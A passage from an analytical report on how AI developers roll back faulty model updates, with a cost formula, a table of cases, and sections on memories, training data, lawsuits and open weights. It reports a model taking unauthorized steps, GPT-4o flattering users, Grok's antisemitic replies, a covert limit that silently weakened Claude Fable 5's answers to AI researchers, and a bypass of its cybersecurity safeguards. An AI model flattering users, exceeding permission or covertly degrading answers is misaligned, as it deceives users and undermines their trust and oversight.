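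In its API notes for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reports shorter outputs and better results on demanding tasks, but does not mention the withheld version or give results for honesty and asking permission. It is also unclear whether engineers continued training GPT-6.1 Astra or started again from an earlier version. If they continued, they would have kept more of its gains, but would also have had to check that its bad habits were gone and not just harder to notice.

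### What can go wrong with each policy

A repair can overshoot and create a new problem. GPT-6.1 Astra became less lazy but took more unauthorized steps, and training against flattery can make a model seem cold. A developer that tests a repaired version only for the original fault would miss such changes, so the repair needs the same full testing as any other update. This testing lengthens $t_f$, which strengthens the case for reverting in the meantime.

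Reverting can also cause conflict inside the company. An engineer who writes as josvisser describes halting a website's release and restoring the last good version because the programmers who understood the faulty code were asleep nine time zones away. It was the site's first rollback in ten years. Colleagues were furious because the release contained many people's work, all of which had to wait another week. A new set of model weights can also combine the work of many teams. Developers could reduce the pressure not to revert by making smaller updates, so that each rollback discards less.

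A rollback can also leave the cause undiscovered. Anthropic restored its earlier sampling code in September 2025, but the compiler bug was still there for it to work around. Once the old version is back, complaints stop, engineers get no new examples of the fault, and other projects start to look more urgent. The simple model ignores this by assuming that the repaired version arrives on the same day either way. If reverting delays it by $d$ days, users go without the improvements for that time, and reverting is better only if

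$$(h-b)(t_f-t_r) > S + b\,d$$

In the original example, reverting was better by $91-20=71$. With a daily benefit of 3, a delay of 24 days would cancel that advantage. Developers can shorten the delay by saving the faulty version and the requests that exposed the problem, then rerunning those requests on that version using a few servers that no customer uses.

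## How quickly and how completely updates were reversed

Developers have taken from about a day to two weeks to restore the old version, while the simple model of reverting assumed one day. They began restoring it only after they had recognized the fault and decided what to do.

The table divides each case into periods, split at the recognition of the problem and the decision to reverse the update. A dash means that a period can't be distinguished from the one before it using the published dates.

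| Case | What changed | Release to recognition | Recognition to decision | Decision to last user | Longest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok instructions, July 2025 | Prompt | At most 13 hours | 3 hours or more | Up to 4 days, with the bot off | After the decision |
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | Prompt | At most 4 days | Immediate | Not published | Before the decision |
| Claude Code effort, March 2026 | Setting | 34 days | – | Not published, probably short | Before the decision |
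| GPT-5.2 Extended thinking, January 2026 | Setting | 25 days | – | – | Unknown |
| Claude Code caching fault, March 2026 | Harness | 15 days | – | Until users updated | Before the decision |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Safeguard | About a day | – | A day or more | About equal |
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | Serving stack | 30 days | – | 14 days | Before the decision |
| Claude corrupted tokens, August 2025 | Serving stack | 2.4 days | – | 5 days | After the decision |
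| Claude compiler fault, August 2025 | Serving stack | 9 or 10 days | – | 8 days | Before the decision |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Weights | 3 days | Under a day | 1 to 2 days | Before the decision |
| o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | Weights | Under a week | – | Not published | Unknown |
| GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o, August 2025 | Weights | About a day | – | 4 days | After the decision |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | Weights | 30 days | – | – | Unknown |

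### Which part took longest

Engineers often assume that noticing a fault takes longer than removing it. If noticing includes finding the cause and choosing a remedy, that was true, or very probably true, in six of these thirteen cases. Removing the fault took longer in three cases, and the two took about the same time in one. Outsiders can't tell which took longer in the other three.

Two of the exceptions were obvious faults. Sam Altman agreed to bring back GPT-4o about a day after OpenAI removed it, but OpenAI took four more days to return it to every paying user's menu. xAI stopped Grok's antisemitic replies within 16 hours by disabling the bot, which left people on X without Grok until xAI repaired it.

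The third exception, the corrupted tokens, is less clear. Anthropic reverted Sonnet 4 five days after Opus 4.1, perhaps because its engineers did not yet know that Sonnet 4 had the fault. If that delay counts as time spent recognizing the fault, the assumption holds in seven cases and fails in two.

The layer that changed does not reliably predict how long a faulty update lasts. A developer can restore a default setting in minutes, but the two faulty settings lasted 25 and 34 days, while OpenAI replaced GPT-4o's faulty weights in about five days. The slowest recorded switch was the repair to Anthropic's router, which had to reach several platforms. Anthropic closed the incident on its status page on September 17, 2025, a day before the repair was complete on Amazon Bedrock. The page covers only Anthropic's own products, so Bedrock customers could not rely on it to learn when the repair had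 reached them.

In all thirteen cases, the developer eventually recognized the regression and the case became public. Some regressions have presumably gone unrecognized for much longer, so the table probably understates how long recognition takes.

A shorter period can do more harm than a longer one. For 24 days, Anthropic's router sent roughly 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Over the next six days the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour. If it averaged 8% over those six days and traffic was steady, the first period contributed $24\times 0.8\approx 19$ units of misrouting and the second $6\times 8=48$, so over 70% of the misrouted requests came in the last six days. In that case, Anthropic would have prevented most of the harm by recognizing the fault on August 29, more than three weeks after it began.

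### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that within hours, AI researchers were attacking a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, which describes its safety tests. When a request about biology or cybersecurity looked dangerous, a weaker model answered it and the user was told. Users whose requests concerned frontier language model development got deliberately weakened answers without being notified. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original wording, which gives pretraining pipelines and AI chip design as examples of such development.

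The next day, Anthropic promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Its statement, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. Hiding the limit had let Anthropic keep it narrower and release the model quickly with very few false positives, a choice the company now called "the wrong tradeoff".

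According to the June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic had updated the safeguard and rewritten its description. In Claude's apps, users now get a notice when Opus answers instead of Fable. In the API, the safeguard blocks the request and returns a reason by default, but customers can choose automatic fallback.

Anthropic stopped hiding the safeguard but still restricts the same kind of work. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, so the visible safeguard may stop more harmless requests than the hidden one weakened. The visible safeguard still seems better for users, because a researcher who knows a request was refused can turn to another tool instead of unknowingly building on a weakened answer. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

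The new notices apply only to new requests. Anthropic's statement offered nothing to people who had already received a weakened answer, and they had no way to tell that it had been weakened.

### Three meanings of a complete reversal

On June 12, three days after launch, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. The US government had placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The model itself was apparently unchanged.

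A developer has restored a model once the previous weights are back in use. Restoring the service also requires bringing back the prompt, filters, settings and access that users had before. Undoing the consequences of the bad version's use is a separate task.

| Case | Model | Service | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Earlier weights restored | Restored with a new system prompt | No clean-up reported |
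| Grok instructions, July 2025 | Unchanged, according to xAI | Restored with new code and prompts | X deleted some posts, but copies remained |
| Claude serving faults, August 2025 | Unchanged | Restored with slightly different sampling | No compensation reported |
| GPT-4o's return, August 2025 | Restored | Restored for paying users only | Not reported |
| Claude Code changes, March and April 2026 | Unchanged | Effort and prompt restored, caching repaired | Anthropic reset usage limits |
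| Fable 5's hidden limit, June 2026 | Unchanged | Limit kept but made visible | Weakened answers not identified |

A fully restored model may still have faults. OpenAI found that the earlier GPT-4o it returned to also flattered users. A restored service can also change again. Within weeks of bringing back GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages from GPT-4o users to other models.

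### Memories and old conversations

ChatGPT can save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. It stores these memories separately from the model's weights, so a rollback doesn't delete them. The April 2025 update had also changed when ChatGPT saved memories.

Suppose a user described a weak business idea to the flattering version, and ChatGPT saved the note "User is about to launch a groundbreaking company." A week later, the restored model would treat the note as fact and might give advice that assumed the idea was good. Old conversations could have a similar effect. When a user reopens one, the model receives the earlier replies as input, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given.

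The evidence for this is indirect. OpenAI had sometimes seen memory make sycophancy worse, but it did not report testing the memories saved during those few days, which it could have done by asking the restored model the same questions with and without them. In the best-documented case of a later model repeating a withdrawn version's words, Grok 4 found the "MechaHitler" meme by searching the web, not in a saved memory.

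Deleting every memory from the affected days could also erase useful information, such as a user's nut allergy. A developer that recorded which model wrote each memory could use a sound model to review only those written by the faulty one. OpenAI's postmortem does not mention any such review.

Some of the reasoning that Claude Code lost to the caching bug may have been recoverable. If it was still stored on the user's computer, a session resumed after the fix could have sent it again. Anthropic has not said whether this happened, and resending the reasoning would not have corrected any edits Claude had made in the meantime.

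### Feedback and outputs in later training

For about five days in April 2025, users rated the flattering model's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI uses such ratings in training, so these could have rewarded flattery in a later model unless OpenAI excluded them. OpenAI has not said what it did with the ratings, and nobody has published evidence that they had this effect.

OpenAI could easily exclude clicks from those days if it kept the dates, but this might not help much. If it collected clicks at a steady rate over the 133 days from the March update until GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August, those five days would account for less than 4% of them. Nearly all the remaining clicks would be on the restored version, which users also found too flattering.

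Serving faults can also distort training data. If a user clicks thumbs-down because a Thai word appeared in an English answer, the server caused the error, but the rating may be used in training as if the model had chosen the word. A developer can avoid this by recording which servers produced each response. The risk is greatest where training is fast, as in Cursor's five-hour cycle, because a new version may have been trained on the bad data before anyone notices the fault.

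Outputs can also get back into a model through public text, such as copies of Grok's July 2025 replies on X. Deleting the posts does not undo the training of a model that has already learned from them. The developer would have to go back to weights from before that training, or train the model further, which might suppress the behaviour. This risk too is plausible, but no case has been confirmed.

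### Harm to users and the lawsuits over ChatGPT

Harm to people is much better documented than harm to later models, but it is hard to trace to a particular update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Their article describes a problem that lasted through the spring and summer of 2025 and does not sort the cases by model version.

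OpenAI could not have sorted them at the time either, because it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. After GPT-5's release, it estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, about 350,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would have shown such signs when the flattering update arrived in April. Many were presumably ill for other reasons, and nobody knows how many the update made worse.

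The lawsuits against OpenAI mostly concern something other than the withdrawn update. By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated cases in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, cover eight more by state attorneys general. Several of the private suits are specific about what OpenAI did wrong:

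- Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, thirteen days before OpenAI began releasing the update. His parents' suit concerns the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Altman sued over ChatGPT's role in California teen's suicide* (2025).
- In seven suits filed in November 2025, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Four of the victims died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reports.
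- A suit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release, according to another article in Fortune (2025).
- A suit over the death of Alice Carrier, who was 24, comes closest to the update. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports the claim that the behaviour OpenAI admitted to in April 2025 was present, in a more acute form, throughout the months she used ChatGPT.

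These are allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* presents OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. If the plaintiffs are right, the rollback could have done little for the people they represent, because the fault was already in the versions OpenAI kept. The rollback may matter more as evidence of what OpenAI knew. By May 2, 2025, OpenAI had publicly written that sycophantic behaviour could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. Plaintiffs could use this in cases where the harm came later, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew before Raine's death.

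GPT-5, released in August, was the more substantial remedy. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, compared it with GPT-4o. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some harm reaches people who never used the model. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former partner had used GPT-4o to write false clinical-style reports about her and had sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes the complaint, which concerns GPT-4o in general. Withdrawing a model doesn't retrieve documents that a user has already sent.

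### Software adapted to the faulty version

Customers who depend on a model adjust their prompts and programs to it, including to its faults. When the company that makes the model fixes a fault, those adjustments may start to do harm. For example, developers who had adapted to the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro found Google's June repair worse for their work.

The longer an update is in use, the greater the risk should be that reversing it will disrupt products built around it. Few companies could have rebuilt a product around GPT-4o's flattery in five days, and none is known to have done so. A month is long enough to rewrite prompts, retest them and release the result to customers.

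Even after a quick reversal, users' workarounds can remain in place and affect the restored model. Someone who told ChatGPT in April 2025 to criticize every idea harshly may have found the restored model needlessly unpleasant. In spring 2026, some Claude Code users wrote scripts or extra instructions to counter the agent's carelessness, and these could make the agent slow or wordy once Anthropic had removed the cause. Nobody seems to have measured such effects, but users can test for them by turning off their workarounds after a rollback.

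The reversal may also require customers to write new code. When Fable 5 declines an API request, Anthropic returns the refusal as a successful response with a special label, so a program that checks only for errors could mistake it for an answer. Customers already had to handle refusals about biology and cybersecurity, but a company that used Fable 5 only to develop language models may not have prepared for refusals. Under the hidden limit, its program would have received an ordinary-looking answer of lower quality.

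### Weights that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model from everyone. In April 2024, Microsoft's WizardLM team released the WizardLM-2 family of models and took it down about a day later. The team said it had accidentally skipped toxicity testing, which Microsoft requires before a release. Other people had already downloaded the weights, and they uploaded copies that anyone could use.

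Microsoft recognized its mistake with WizardLM-2 faster than OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's flattery, but it could not ensure that every downloaded copy was deleted. If 1,000 people had downloaded a model and each independently had a 99% chance of deleting it when asked, the chance that every copy would disappear would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. Anyone with a remaining copy could make thousands more. Because Microsoft had not tested WizardLM-2 for toxicity, people who kept a copy had to test it themselves to find out whether it was toxic.

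Google made a narrower withdrawal in November 2025, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's family of open models, had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, and said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for factual questions. The removal made casual visitors less likely to mistake Gemma's inventions for fact, but Google did not change the model. Developers could still use it through the API, and anyone could still download the weights.

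Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it had not published the weights. If it had published them, the suspension would have stopped only the copies that Anthropic and its cloud partners were running. The developer of an open model can publish a repaired version, and companies that host the model may adopt it. But people who run their own copies have to hear about the repair, decide they want it and replace the files themselves.
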